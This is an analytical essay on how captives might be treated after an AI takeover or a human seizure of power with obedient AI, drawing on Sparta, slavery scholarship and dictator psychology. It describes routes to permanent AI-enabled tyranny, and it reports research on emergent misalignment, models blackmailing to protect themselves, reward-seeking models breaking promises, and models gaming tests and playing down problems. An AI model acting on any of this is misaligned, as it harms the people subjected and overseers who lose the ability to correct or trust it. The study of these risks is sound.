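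Some historians doubt parts of this story too. Thucydides tells it alongside events of 424 BC, when 700 helots went north to fight under the Spartan general Brasidas. According to the blog Sparta Reconsidered (2012), the historian Nigel Kennell finds it hard to believe that helots would have volunteered just after such a massacre, and places it at some unknown earlier date. Annalisa Paradiso also calls the timing suspect in *Spartan Suspicions and the Massacre, Again* (2017), and suggests that the Spartans could have divided the men into groups and killed them in several chasms in Laconia. If the massacre happened at all, it may have been the only one of its kind, and remembered for generations for that reason.

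Thucydides attributes the killing to fear, saying that Spartan policy towards the helots had always aimed mainly at guarding against them. Fear also explains the krypteia and the declaration of war fairly well. The yearly beatings and the drunken performances look more like attempts to make the helots feel inferior, though they may also have frightened them into obedience. So rank mattered in Sparta as well as labour. But the helots' labour best explains why the Spartans didn't kill or expel everyone they feared.

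### Slavery as a suspended execution

Patterson argues that slavery nearly always began as a substitute for death, usually in war, though it could also be death by starvation or execution for a crime. The master spared the slave's life, and in return the slave became powerless. Patterson calls this "a conditional commutation" because the execution could still go ahead if the slave stopped submitting.

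Patterson identifies three features of slavery. The master has almost total power over the slave. The slave has no recognised claim on parents, children or ancestors, which he calls *natal alienation*. And the slave has no honour, while the master gains honour from having a slave. Such a person is *socially dead*, since in the eyes of the community he exists only through his master. This was almost literally true of Tupinambá captives, who could touch a dead man's weapons because they no longer counted as fully alive.

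The Messenian helots fit it less well, because they lived on land they thought of as their own and never forgot that they were Messenians. Patterson observes that attempts to enslave a conquered people as a group in their own country have almost always failed, because the people support one another and know where to run. Sparta's long success was unusual, and its constant fear of the helots may have been one result of holding them this way.

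The historian Vincent Brown, in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery*, questions whether social death describes the lives of enslaved people. He begins with a woman who died on the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786, and whom the other captives had admired as an orator and singer. An uproar broke out when the crew herded the women below deck before they could see her body go into the water. The captives had clearly formed a community that the crew didn't recognise. Patterson would partly agree. He writes that slaves had strong ties to one another, though their masters gave these ties no legal force, and that no group of slaves ever came to share its masters' low opinion of it.

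Slaves could keep their self-respect, partly because their masters had no direct access to their minds. This makes captivity under human masters a little less bleak than the phrase "social death" suggests. The same may not be true of captivity under an AI, because a very advanced AI might be able to read or rewrite its captives' minds.

What a captor wants determines when, or whether, the suspended execution takes place. Aztec society is a useful check on this, because owners there wanted different things from the people they held. *Slavery as Social Death*, a page on the teaching website Medieval Slavery, contrasts two groups. People who sold themselves or their relatives during a famine could hope to buy their freedom later, while warriors captured in battle could expect to be sacrificed. Both groups lived under the same laws and gods, so a general Aztec attitude to the unfree can't explain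 the difference. This is only a partial check on the effects of a rank motive, though, because the sacrifices also had a religious purpose, which was to keep the seasons and time itself going.

### Who was watching

In Hegel's account, the recognition a lord gets from his bondsman is worth very little to him. Patterson answers that real masters didn't depend on it, because they were recognised by other free people, both fellow masters and the many who owned no slaves. Even the poorest of those who owned none could take pride in not being a slave, and they looked up to the slaveholders, whose system gave them that pride. In his later essay, Patterson calls Hegel's supposed crisis of the master "sheer metaphysical nonsense".

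That may be unfair to Hegel. *How Would Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?*, an essay in the journal Logos, points out that Hegel's chapter doesn't refer to any historical slave society, so he may not have been making a claim about one. But Patterson's answer explains the behaviour of actual masters much better, because in both societies the captors made a spectacle of their victims for their own people. A Tupinambá warrior's new names impressed other Tupinambá. According to Plutarch, the helots' drunken performances were for the benefit of young Spartans.

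An AI that ruled alone would have no such audience, and some Caribbean sugar colonies suggest what might happen then. By Patterson's figures, about 91 percent of Jamaica's people in 1730 were slaves. In colonies like this, almost every free person was a master, so there was hardly anyone else to admire the masters. They largely gave up trying to seem honourable, and those who got rich often moved to Europe, where free people could admire their wealth. The slaves gained nothing from this, because their masters still wanted sugar and still whipped the people who produced it.

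If human labour were also of no use to it, a rank-seeking AI without peers might lose interest in people or look for an audience among other AIs. Worse, it might make some humans its audience. In Patterson's account, the free poor were far from equal to the great slaveholders, but not being slaves was enough to give them pride. An AI could likewise raise some people above others and let them enjoy the difference. The favoured group might live well and sincerely admire the AI, but their status would depend on the AI keeping another group in misery. Such an AI might keep more people alive than one that only wanted captives, but it would have a lasting reason to make some of them suffer.

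Patterson's answer to Hegel is weaker for an AI than for human masters. A free farmer in Virginia could move away, carry a gun, and in many cases vote, so a planter could think the farmer's respect meant something. The favoured humans could do nothing comparable without the AI's permission, so an AI that cared about independent recognition would face Hegel's problem again.

### When nobody needs the work

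Sparta kept helots alive for their labour, and that reason for keeping captives would disappear first, because an AI with good robots would have no use for half of anyone's harvest. The need for labour also improved slaves' lives. Farmers need tools and enough food to work, and masters who want another generation of workers have to let people bring up children. Patterson thinks that the promise of eventual freedom motivated slaves more than any whip, and that masters in most slave societies had to free some people to make the promise believable. When Sparta was desperate for soldiers around 370 BC, it offered freedom to helots who would fight. An AI that needed no work from people would have no reason to make or keep such a promise.

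An AI might still keep captives for honour after robots had replaced human labour, but this motive would protect fewer people than a need for workers. The Tupinambá case suggests that an AI motivated by rank would choose people who had been dangerous or important, such as soldiers, leaders or the engineers who built it. Sparta feared its workers, so it killed the bold ones and kept the obedient. An AI that kept captives as trophies might do the opposite, so obedience could give a person the best chance of survival under an AI that feared its workers and the worst under this one.

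The Tupinambá could replace the captives they killed because their enemies remained free. After a takeover, there would be no free people left to raid. An AI that gained rank by killing captives would run out of them unless it bred more, as the Tupinambá did on a small scale when they raised captives' children. Breeding captives could keep humanity alive for a very long time, but the AI would not need a large population, and it would keep people alive partly in order to kill them.

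An AI's treatment of its captives would depend on how it gained rank from them. Treatment varied widely even among human societies that kept slaves largely for prestige. Among the Mende of Sierra Leone, a man gained standing by having many dependants, and he generally treated his slaves so well that a stranger had trouble telling them from free people. On the northwest coast of North America, a chief could show his wealth by killing a dozen slaves at a feast. So we can't predict from a rank motive alone whether captives would live comfortably or badly.

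Some of Sparta's cruelty might also disappear. Fear drove much of it, and an AI that could guard people with a tiny fraction of its resources would have little reason to murder the strongest among them. It could still humiliate them if it had someone to impress or wanted them humiliated.

The helots' fear of Sparta had a limit too, because Sparta had enemies. In 371 BC Thebes defeated the Spartan army at Leuctra and then marched on Sparta itself. According to Kennell's *Agreste genus*, Sparta lost a third of its territory, more than half its farmland and most of its helots. Messenia became a free state. Many Laconian helots had joined the revolt, but the Thebans went home, and Laconia's helots remained under Spartan rule for centuries more. People under an AI that had taken over the whole world would be in a worse position than either group, because there would be no outside power to defeat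 it.

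## A human ruler with obedient AI

AI might help a person seize power without ever seizing it for itself. If developers learn to make AI do exactly what its owner wants, one person or a small group could use it to do all the work and all the policing in the world. This would not be an AI takeover, since the AI would be obeying the people in charge of it. But everyone else would live under a power they couldn't resist, and the ruler, being human, would have human social drives, which an AI might lack.

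The Tupinambá and the Spartans had those drives too, but they depended on other people to fight beside them or grow their food. A ruler with obedient AI wouldn't depend on anyone.

### Servitude or grateful comfort

In February 2026, readers argued about this case in the comments on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks how soon superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. In its simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years.

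The commenter cousin_it objected that the paper omits outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. He thought these were typical when *alignment*, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, nearly succeeds. He worried most that powerful people would align AI to themselves and "lord it over the powerless forever".

Bostrom's model gives life after a successful launch a positive value. Suppose we add a third outcome, 1,400 years of servitude, in which each year is as bad as a good year is good. Each percentage point of servitude then cancels one percentage point of success. With a 30 percent chance of success, 20 percent of servitude and 50 percent of death, the launch is worth 140 good years, still more than the 40 people would have without it. If success and servitude are equally likely, the launch is worth nothing. If servitude is ten times as bad, a 3 percent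 chance of it cancels a 30 percent chance of success. So the objection matters a great deal if servitude is fairly likely or extremely bad.

One reader thought Bostrom had deliberately set such outcomes aside, along with aliens and other exotic topics. Another replied that fates worse than death happen every day, and that the medicine Bostrom imagines would make much worse ones possible, because a ruler who could keep his friends healthy for 1,400 years could also keep a prisoner alive that long.

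Another commenter under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that nobody needs servants once machines are better at everything. That would remove one reason to subjugate people, but it could also endanger them, since the helots were kept alive for their labour. The commenter thought the outcome would depend on whether the powerful are sadistic or just mostly selfish. Selfish people will help the poor if they have to give up almost nothing, or if they get public recognition for it, such as their name on a building.

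cousin_it answered that the powerful want to feel socially dominant, which is neither an economic motive nor quite the same as wanting to harm people. As a child, he visited a restaurant with waiters for the first time and felt that being served was partly "an ugly dominance ritual". He sees kings who make their subjects say "Your Majesty" as a stronger version of the same thing.

These examples are good evidence that people enjoy deference, but waiters and courtiers are not usually in agony. A ruler who only wanted deference could let his subjects live very well. One commenter imagined the head of an AI company as God-Emperor of a luxurious utopia where he has brainwashed everyone into thanking him for eternal life. The commenter considered this far from ideal but much better than a world with death and suffering. These subjects would closely resemble the adoring fans Byrnes's pessimist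 describes.

When the same commenter asked him to detail his fears, cousin_it suggested that rulers might make people act out a war, breed them selectively, alter their minds so that they love to serve, or sell them to other rich people. He had no particular scenario in mind, but expected absolute power over others to turn out badly.

cousin_it's best argument is about several people sharing power. Someone had told him that, since humans are partly altruistic, some future rulers would set up "nature preserves" where powerless people could live happily. He asked why most people would end up there and not with a less kind ruler, and got no answer. If 100 rulers divide eight billion people equally and two of the rulers are sadists, the sadists have 160 million people between them. They might soon have more, because someone who enjoys having subjects will try harder to collect them than someone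 who merely wishes people well. The kind rulers could intervene, but only if they cared enough to risk a war against other rulers' AI armies.

A commenter who doubted that they would intervene asked, "How's veganism doing?" Most people who dislike cruelty still buy factory-farmed meat because it is cheap, so the comparison works better for people whose labour is useful than for people nobody needs. Another commenter mentioned the video game Minecraft, which has a mode that gives players nearly unlimited power. Many people play in this mode without torturing the villagers. A third commenter admitted to torturing some, and warned that plenty of similar people couldn't be trusted with such power over real humans. The villagers feel nothing, so players are probably crueller to them than they would be to people. Players are also fairly ordinary people, which someone who takes over the world probably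 isn't.

### The personalities of dictators

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that many dictators had high levels of four overlapping traits, which psychologists call the *Dark Tetrad*. The definitions in this table are theirs, and the last column is an inference from them:

| Trait | What it involves | What a ruler with this trait might want from people who are no longer useful |
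| --- | --- | --- |
| Machiavellianism | Manipulating and deceiving others, indifference to morality, obsession with power or wealth | Nothing |
| Psychopathy | Boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt | Nothing |
| Narcissism | An inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration | Admiration |
| Sadism | Pleasure in other people's pain | Suffering |

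A ruler who was only Machiavellian or psychopathic would therefore resemble an indifferent AI once machines had replaced human workers. Narcissism and sadism are closer to a desire for rank, since both give the ruler a reason to keep some people alive. A narcissist might treat those people well as long as they admired him, but a sadist would not.

Althaus and Baumann mainly discuss Hitler, Mao and Stalin. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing people and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and filmed as they died. His minister Albert Speer said Hitler loved the film and watched it over and over. All three also devoted enormous resources to personality cults, which fits narcissism well.

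These cases are few, and Althaus and Baumann chose them because the men did so much harm. No psychologist could examine them, so any diagnosis relies on biographies and memoirs, some of which are disputed. The story about Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many China scholars have criticised for its use of sources. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who caused great harm and overlook them in leaders who did more good.

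Personality might also matter less than circumstances. Unstable countries and extremist ideologies produce atrocities, and power itself may make people worse. Althaus and Baumann agree that ideology has plausibly affected history more than individual leaders' personalities have. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. They also list rulers of fairly autocratic states who adopted relatively beneficial policies, including Atatürk and Lee Kuan Yew. This list is as selective as the list of tyrants, but it suggests that autocrats vary a lot.

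With obedient AI, the ruler's personality would probably matter more than it ever has. Stalin needed thousands of officials to believe in communism, or at least to fear him, and they influenced how his orders worked out. An AI that simply carried out orders would remove that influence, for better or worse.

### How common such people are

Dark traits are not rare. *What is malevolence?*, a later post on the same subject, reports a meta-analysis of 16 samples from Western countries that put the rate of psychopathy among adults at about 4.5 percent. The rate was 1.2 percent on a stricter test that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, and 12.9 percent in samples of managers, executives and other professionals. Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder range from about 2 to 6 percent, depending on how many symptoms must cause problems in someone's life.

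The post also analyses a survey of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries. Nearly 17 percent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 percent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two.

Agreeing with a dramatic sentence takes no effort, and respondents may have been thinking of murderers or war criminals, so the survey doesn't show that a sixth of humanity would torture people if it could. But people have reasons to hide dark traits, and the most dangerous people are probably the best at hiding them. According to the post, such surveys therefore probably underestimate how common the traits are.

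Even if few people are malevolent, they could make up a large share of those who would take over the world. Suppose 2 percent of people have dangerously strong dark traits, and that they are ten times as likely as others to seize total power when they get the chance. Out of 10,000 people with the chance, 200 have these traits and 9,800 don't, so the odds that the person who seizes power is malevolent are 2,000 to 9,800, or about 17 percent. If malevolent people are fifty times as likely to do it, the chance is about 51 percent. Nobody knows the real factor, and the other people who would seize absolute power aren't a random sample of the population either.

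A sadist with advanced AI might not need human victims. According to *What is malevolence?*, experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether their victim is actually suffering. If so, an unfeeling robot that screamed would not satisfy them, but an artificial mind that could suffer might.

### Judging each takeover by the fact that it happened

The researcher Tom Davidson compares takeover by humans and by AI in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. One reason is that he expects the average future AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does. He argues that evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them much more closely than any society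 monitors people.

Davidson's most important point is that we have to judge each takeover given that it happened, because the people and AIs that take over the world aren't average. A human who has seized power probably has stronger dark traits than most people. If an AI has seized power, its developers' attempt to align it has failed, so its values may be much worse than we would have expected beforehand.

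Even if the average AI has better values than the average human, the AIs that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do. Suppose we score everyone's values, where higher is better, and the scores follow bell curves with an average of 0 for humans and 1 for AIs. AI values are much harder to predict, so the standard deviation is 1 for humans and 3 for AIs. If everyone who scores below −2 would seize power, the humans who do so score about −2.4 on average, and the AIs about −3.6. These numbers are invented, but Davidson draws a graph with the same pattern.

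He then argues that the graph makes AI look worse than it should. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and respect the law, and less on what they want in the long run. An AI could have learned fairly good goals and still lack this restraint. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI's restraint failed, but only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

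The same reasoning applies to humans, because an idealist who thinks a cause justifies anything might also seize power. This is only slightly reassuring, since sincere ideals and dark traits can coexist. *What is malevolence?* points out that Stalin repeatedly risked his life and freedom for communism before he came to power.

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do "literally evil things" out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange values would have no such motive, and developers will try not to give it one. He also allows that a human ruler might improve after the takeover. People with dark traits often do harm for gain, and someone who already has everything has much less to gain. This is a good reason to expect less fraud and fewer purges, but it doesn't apply to a ruler who enjoys cruelty for its own sake.

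Davidson is less confident about future AI systems, because a growing part of their training rewards them for finishing tasks in automated environments, where kindness makes no difference. Such training could produce an AI that wants to make constant progress and never waste resources, much like the indifferent AI that burns the biosphere. His verdict is also mostly about how much value the ruler would create in the long run, and a universe full of happy AIs could do well by that standard even if every human had died.

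### Whether a human ruler would at least keep people alive

Several readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. The commenter evhub argued that Davidson might be right about AI that learns mainly from text and a little human feedback, but not about AI trained extensively to achieve results. He expected such training to make alignment much harder, which would make takeovers more likely and worse. Developers have since come to rely heavily on this kind of training, so his objection is stronger than it was in 2025.

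Another commenter argued that neural networks often learn goals that their trainers never intended, such as finding rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Someone replied that this goal is wrong but not alien, since people can easily understand it. The first commenter accepted the criticism and admitted having no strong evidence that more advanced systems would have stranger goals.

His second argument was that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent human wants humanity to die out. This is probably the best argument against Davidson, at least for people who care mainly about human survival. An opponent replied that no human has ever had enough power to test that claim. Hitler protected his inner circle partly because he needed its help, and he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone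 on Earth with something he preferred.

The first commenter answered that, apart from physical needs, most of what people want involves other people. In the commenter's view, people who want unconditional love, or want everyone to cower before them, want it from humans and wouldn't be satisfied by an AI imitation. The opponent predicted that they would be, since developers could make AIs funnier, braver and more attractive than any human companion.

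The problem of substitute subordinates also arises here, but a human ruler seems much more likely than an AI to insist on human ones. He grew up among people, has compared himself with them all his life, and probably has old rivals he wants to see his success. So a human takeover would probably leave at least some people alive, though perhaps not many. If a ruler like Hitler killed 95 percent of today's population, about 400 million people would remain, but a ruler who only wanted a court and an audience could manage with a few thousand.

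The two commenters also disagreed about how much survival would be worth. The opponent saw little moral difference between extinction and the survival of a powerless group under a tyrant. The other saw an enormous difference because conditions could improve as long as people existed, though that depends on whether anyone could ever end the tyranny.

### How one person's rule could become permanent

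*Lock-in* is a situation so stable that no one in it can change it. Althaus and Baumann warn that someone like Hitler or Stalin might achieve lock-in with aligned AI and *mind uploading* (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer). No one could then restrain the ruler's sadism. Past tyrannies have ended in several ways, and AI could block each of them.

Human rulers can lose power when their soldiers change sides. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who had been ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. In 1989, the Romanian army turned against Nicolae Ceaușescu, who was executed on 25 December. A ruler with robot soldiers wouldn't have to worry about this, because the robots would all run the same obedient software. Strikes would also fail, because AI would run the power stations and the railways.

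**Opponents organise in secret.** In 1974 a group of junior officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in a day, after months of planning that the secret police failed to stop. Human surveillance agencies never have enough staff to listen to every conversation. East Germany's Stasi employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, or one for every 180. An AI could listen to everyone continuously and understand everything it heard.

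**The ruler dies.** Communist rule survived Stalin and Mao, but it became much less murderous after they died. Within weeks of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors announced an amnesty for more than a million prisoners. Mao's successors arrested his closest allies within a month of his death. A ruler with advanced medicine might not die of old age, and one who uploaded his mind could keep backups. Even if he died, the AI could continue to carry out his instructions.

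**A successor may have different goals.** General Franco chose Juan Carlos to succeed him as Spain's head of state and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the dictatorship. The Soviet Communist Party chose Gorbachev, whose reforms led to the end of the Soviet Union. Humans can't copy their goals into a successor, but an AI could keep exact copies of its instructions in thousands of places, compare them regularly and repair any that had changed.

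A ruler needs all four protections for his rule to last. Suppose each of the four dangers has a 2 percent chance of ending a tyranny each year. Together they end it after about 13 years on average. If the ruler removes three of them and leaves one, the average is only 50 years. If he instead reduces all four risks to one in a million per year, the average is 250,000 years.

Foreign armies defeated other tyrants, including Hitler and Pol Pot, but someone who ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. His weak point might be the AI itself. A human army rarely changes sides all at once, but a million copies of one program share the same flaws, so a hacker or an engineer who had hidden an instruction in the program could turn all of them against him. The AI could also stop obeying him and rule in his place, which would not necessarily be better for people.

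The ruler might also change his mind. Over thousands of years, someone with nothing to fear could become kinder, or lose interest in his subjects and let them govern themselves. He could equally become crueller, and nobody could stop him. A ruler who didn't trust his future self could order the AI to follow his present wishes forever and ignore later orders. People would then have to live under those wishes even if he came to regret them.

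## Language models that say humans should be enslaved

Today's AI systems can't take over the world, but researchers can train and question them and watch what they do. *Language models*, the systems behind chatbots, learn from a vast amount of human writing, which features many tyrants. After certain kinds of extra training, some of them say that humans should be enslaved. The evidence that these models have a rank motive is much weaker than such statements make it seem.

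### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered and named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little more on a narrow task. The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security holes. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, its answers included malicious advice and claims that humans should be enslaved.

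*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls they also tried. Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational material. So the security holes alone don't explain the effect. It seems to depend on what the code implies about its author, since a helper who slips a security hole into someone's program looks malicious and a teacher who demonstrates one doesn't.

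The effect also occurs without code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times, and another AI judged between 17 and 35 percent of the answers misaligned. When they trained the same models on good advice instead, at most 0.4 percent of the answers were misaligned, or one in 240.

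Even the worst of these models gave acceptable or merely confused answers about two-thirds of the time. That is odd behaviour for a system whose goal is to rule people, since such a system should either state the goal consistently or hide it.

### Ruling people or killing them

The usual misalignment scores don't distinguish answers that call for enslaving people from answers that call for killing them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that reproduced the insecure-code result, counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. A call for slavery, a call for extermination and a suggestion to rob a bank count equally. An answer that only expresses a desire for more power doesn't count, unless the desire is to gain or use that power harmfully.

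The questions also influence the answers. Five of the 44 prompts in the main test concern power, and one asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. Unsurprisingly, some answers to that prompt describe ruling people.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on a broader set of 179 prompts. From reading the answers, they had the impression that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. This suggests that the training data affects how a model misbehaves.

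*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) comes closer to a separate count. It gives models 240 unfinished sentences in eight categories, including "Power Seeking and Control" and "Harm and Violence", and collects three completions of each, or 90 per category. But the categories describe the prompts, so a model could still complete a sentence about power by proposing to kill everyone who resists.

To compare the two motives, someone would have to sort the answers by their proposed treatment of people. Even a call for slavery leaves the motive ambiguous, because a master may mainly want labour, as the Spartans did.

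### A villain learned from human writing

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training on human text, and that later training on bad examples strengthens a villainous one. A villain would be expected to write harmful code, so imitating one helps the model match its new training data. A model imitating a villain may also express hostile views about humanity, such as that humans should be enslaved.

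Wang and colleagues tested this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to things people can recognise. Out of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked 1,000 that became more active after training on bad answers. They then turned each one up or down and kept the ten that affected misalignment most.

The strongest of the ten features activates on speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Many of the other nine activate on sarcasm, so the misaligned models may partly be imitating someone who gives terrible advice as a joke.

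In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers. A reward is only a number, so the model had no villainous text to copy. It became misaligned anyway, and a version without safety training sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. This suggests the persona was already in the model and the rewards made it more prominent.

Vetter and colleagues looked for the character's origins. When they turned up one feature in Google's Gemma 2 model, it produced the sentence "One world, one people, all worshipping me". An AI that actually wanted this would resemble the one with adoring fans in Byrnes's argument. Turning the same feature down in misaligned versions of Gemma 2 reduced the share of misaligned answers from 17–28 percent to about 1 percent. They report that most of the features that cause misalignment involve pursuing power and control.

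They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. Many described fictional villains, coercive control or submission, often on blogs and fan sites. This is some evidence that models learn to talk about domination from what people write about it.

The researchers chose about 30 features per model to test, favouring those whose descriptions mentioned themes such as harm, manipulation or attempts to bypass a model's rules. The emphasis on domination therefore partly reflects this choice. They also used a public collection of documents in place of the models' unpublished training data, and a document that activates a feature may not have helped create that feature.

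Training a model on text about tyrants doesn't seem to be enough to make it behave like one. Vetter and colleagues turned the web documents into questions and answers and fine-tuned models on them, but the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, from a model that was often incoherent. The results were clearer when another AI wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Misalignment then reached 10.4 percent in one model, compared with 4.0 percent when the AI started from random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects the assistant's role to a character the model has already learned.

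### Coercion without a villain

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that language models make threats and blackmail people because they have learned how people behave when power is very unequal, not because the models have a flawed character. Their theory uses the anthropologist Alan Fiske's four basic kinds of human relationship: sharing as a group, ranking by authority, keeping things equal and trading at a price.

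In their account, blackmail combines an authority's coercion with a market exchange, since the blackmailer demands something in return for keeping quiet. Training text contains many milder versions, such as unequal treaties, debt deals and take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Models usually cooperate because most everyday human dealings are cooperative, but they can follow coercive patterns instead when they have leverage over someone or face a threat.

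This may not predict subjugation after a takeover, even though power would never be more unequal. A coercive bargain requires the weaker side to have something the stronger side wants, and people might have nothing left to offer. Authority in Fiske's sense, by contrast, comes with a duty to protect subordinates, so an AI that faithfully copied human hierarchies might copy this duty too.

Sornette and colleagues argue from theory and don't measure how common these patterns are in training data. Their account is also hard to refute, because almost anything a model does will resemble something people have done. They still make the useful point that an AI could learn to dominate people as a tactic, even if it has no villainous character or desire for rank.

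### From saying to wanting

A model can call for slavery without planning to enslave anyone, as an actor playing a tyrant can. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that language models might express a desire for power merely because their training data contains similar text.

A model's actions in a test are better evidence than its statements. Sornette and colleagues describe simulations by the AI company Anthropic in which many leading models faced conflicting goals or a threat to their continued operation. Some resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage, even after acknowledging that this was unethical. But these models used coercion to protect themselves or their goals, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does, and showed no sign of trying to rank above their victims.

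A model with a stable motive to outrank others would keep trying to do so in many different settings, even when it gained nothing else by it. The misaligned behavior in these experiments seems much less stable. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o by training it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving about 0.5 percent of answers misaligned.

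This is weaker evidence against a rank motive than it might seem, because training changes a model whether or not the model would object, and a chatbot that answers single questions has no chance to resist. But the evidence is easier to explain if the villain is one of many characters the model can play.

An AI that is only playing a character could still be dangerous. If it ran a large part of the economy and played a tyrant for years, the people under it would be little better off because it was acting. Their fate would depend on the kind of tyrant it imitated, since many fictional tyrants want living subjects, but many fictional machines exterminate humanity.

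### Models that side with their grader

The evidence is better for reward-seeking, a motive unrelated to wanting to rank above people. Developers use automated *graders* to score a model's work during training. A *reward-seeker* is a model that learns to pursue whatever the grader rewards, even against its users' or developers' wishes. It is hard to detect because it behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

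Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one harmless style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preferences over users'.

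They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average across 14 coding tests. The model's preference between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed comparatively little during training when the documents set them against each other, so the model probably wasn't just becoming more obedient to everyone.

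Another test had more serious consequences. The model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards completed tasks, and the other that it rewards honesty:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completed tasks | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
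| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to gain from it. It showed no wish to harm or humiliate the supervisor. An indifferent AI would treat people much the same way.

Højmark and colleagues cite similar signs in other models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current systems routinely write programs that pass only the specific tests they face, and play down problems in their work. It argues that misalignment increasingly looks like a wish to score well.

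The effect may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a 2026 post by vigji, applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have differed in a relevant way, or reward-seeking may depend on the model.

A more serious limitation is that the method can't distinguish reward-seeking as a terminal goal from reward-seeking as an instrumental one. An AI that secretly wanted to outrank everyone might please its grader so that developers wouldn't modify it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to favour the simpler explanation that an AI can pursue reward directly, without reasoning about any further purpose. This makes a hidden desire to outrank others less likely but doesn't rule it out.

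After a takeover, a reward-seeker might seize control of its grader and give itself whatever score it liked. Like the pi calculator, it would then have no use for people. If it specifically wanted human approval, it might keep some human graders alive or build replacements, like the AI in AI 2027 that creates approving creatures.

### How a motive spreads in training

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a toy model where rewards depend only on the quality of an action. Another trait has no effect on the reward, but it becomes more common during training if it tends to occur in high-quality actions, and rarer if it tends to occur in low-quality ones.

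The study predicts these changes with the *Price equation*, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and score ÷ average score.

The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score higher. Suppose that half of a model's answers have the trait and score 0.6 on average, while the rest average 0.4. The overall average is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.05, so the trait's share rises by 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1, from 50 to 60 percent. If the scores stay the same, more than 98 percent of answers will have the trait after ten rounds. But if no answers had the trait at the start, the covariance would be zero and the trait could never spread.

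Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training should select for reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely. A plausible reason is that working out what the grader rewards can help with every kind of task, while tricks for one kind are useless in another.

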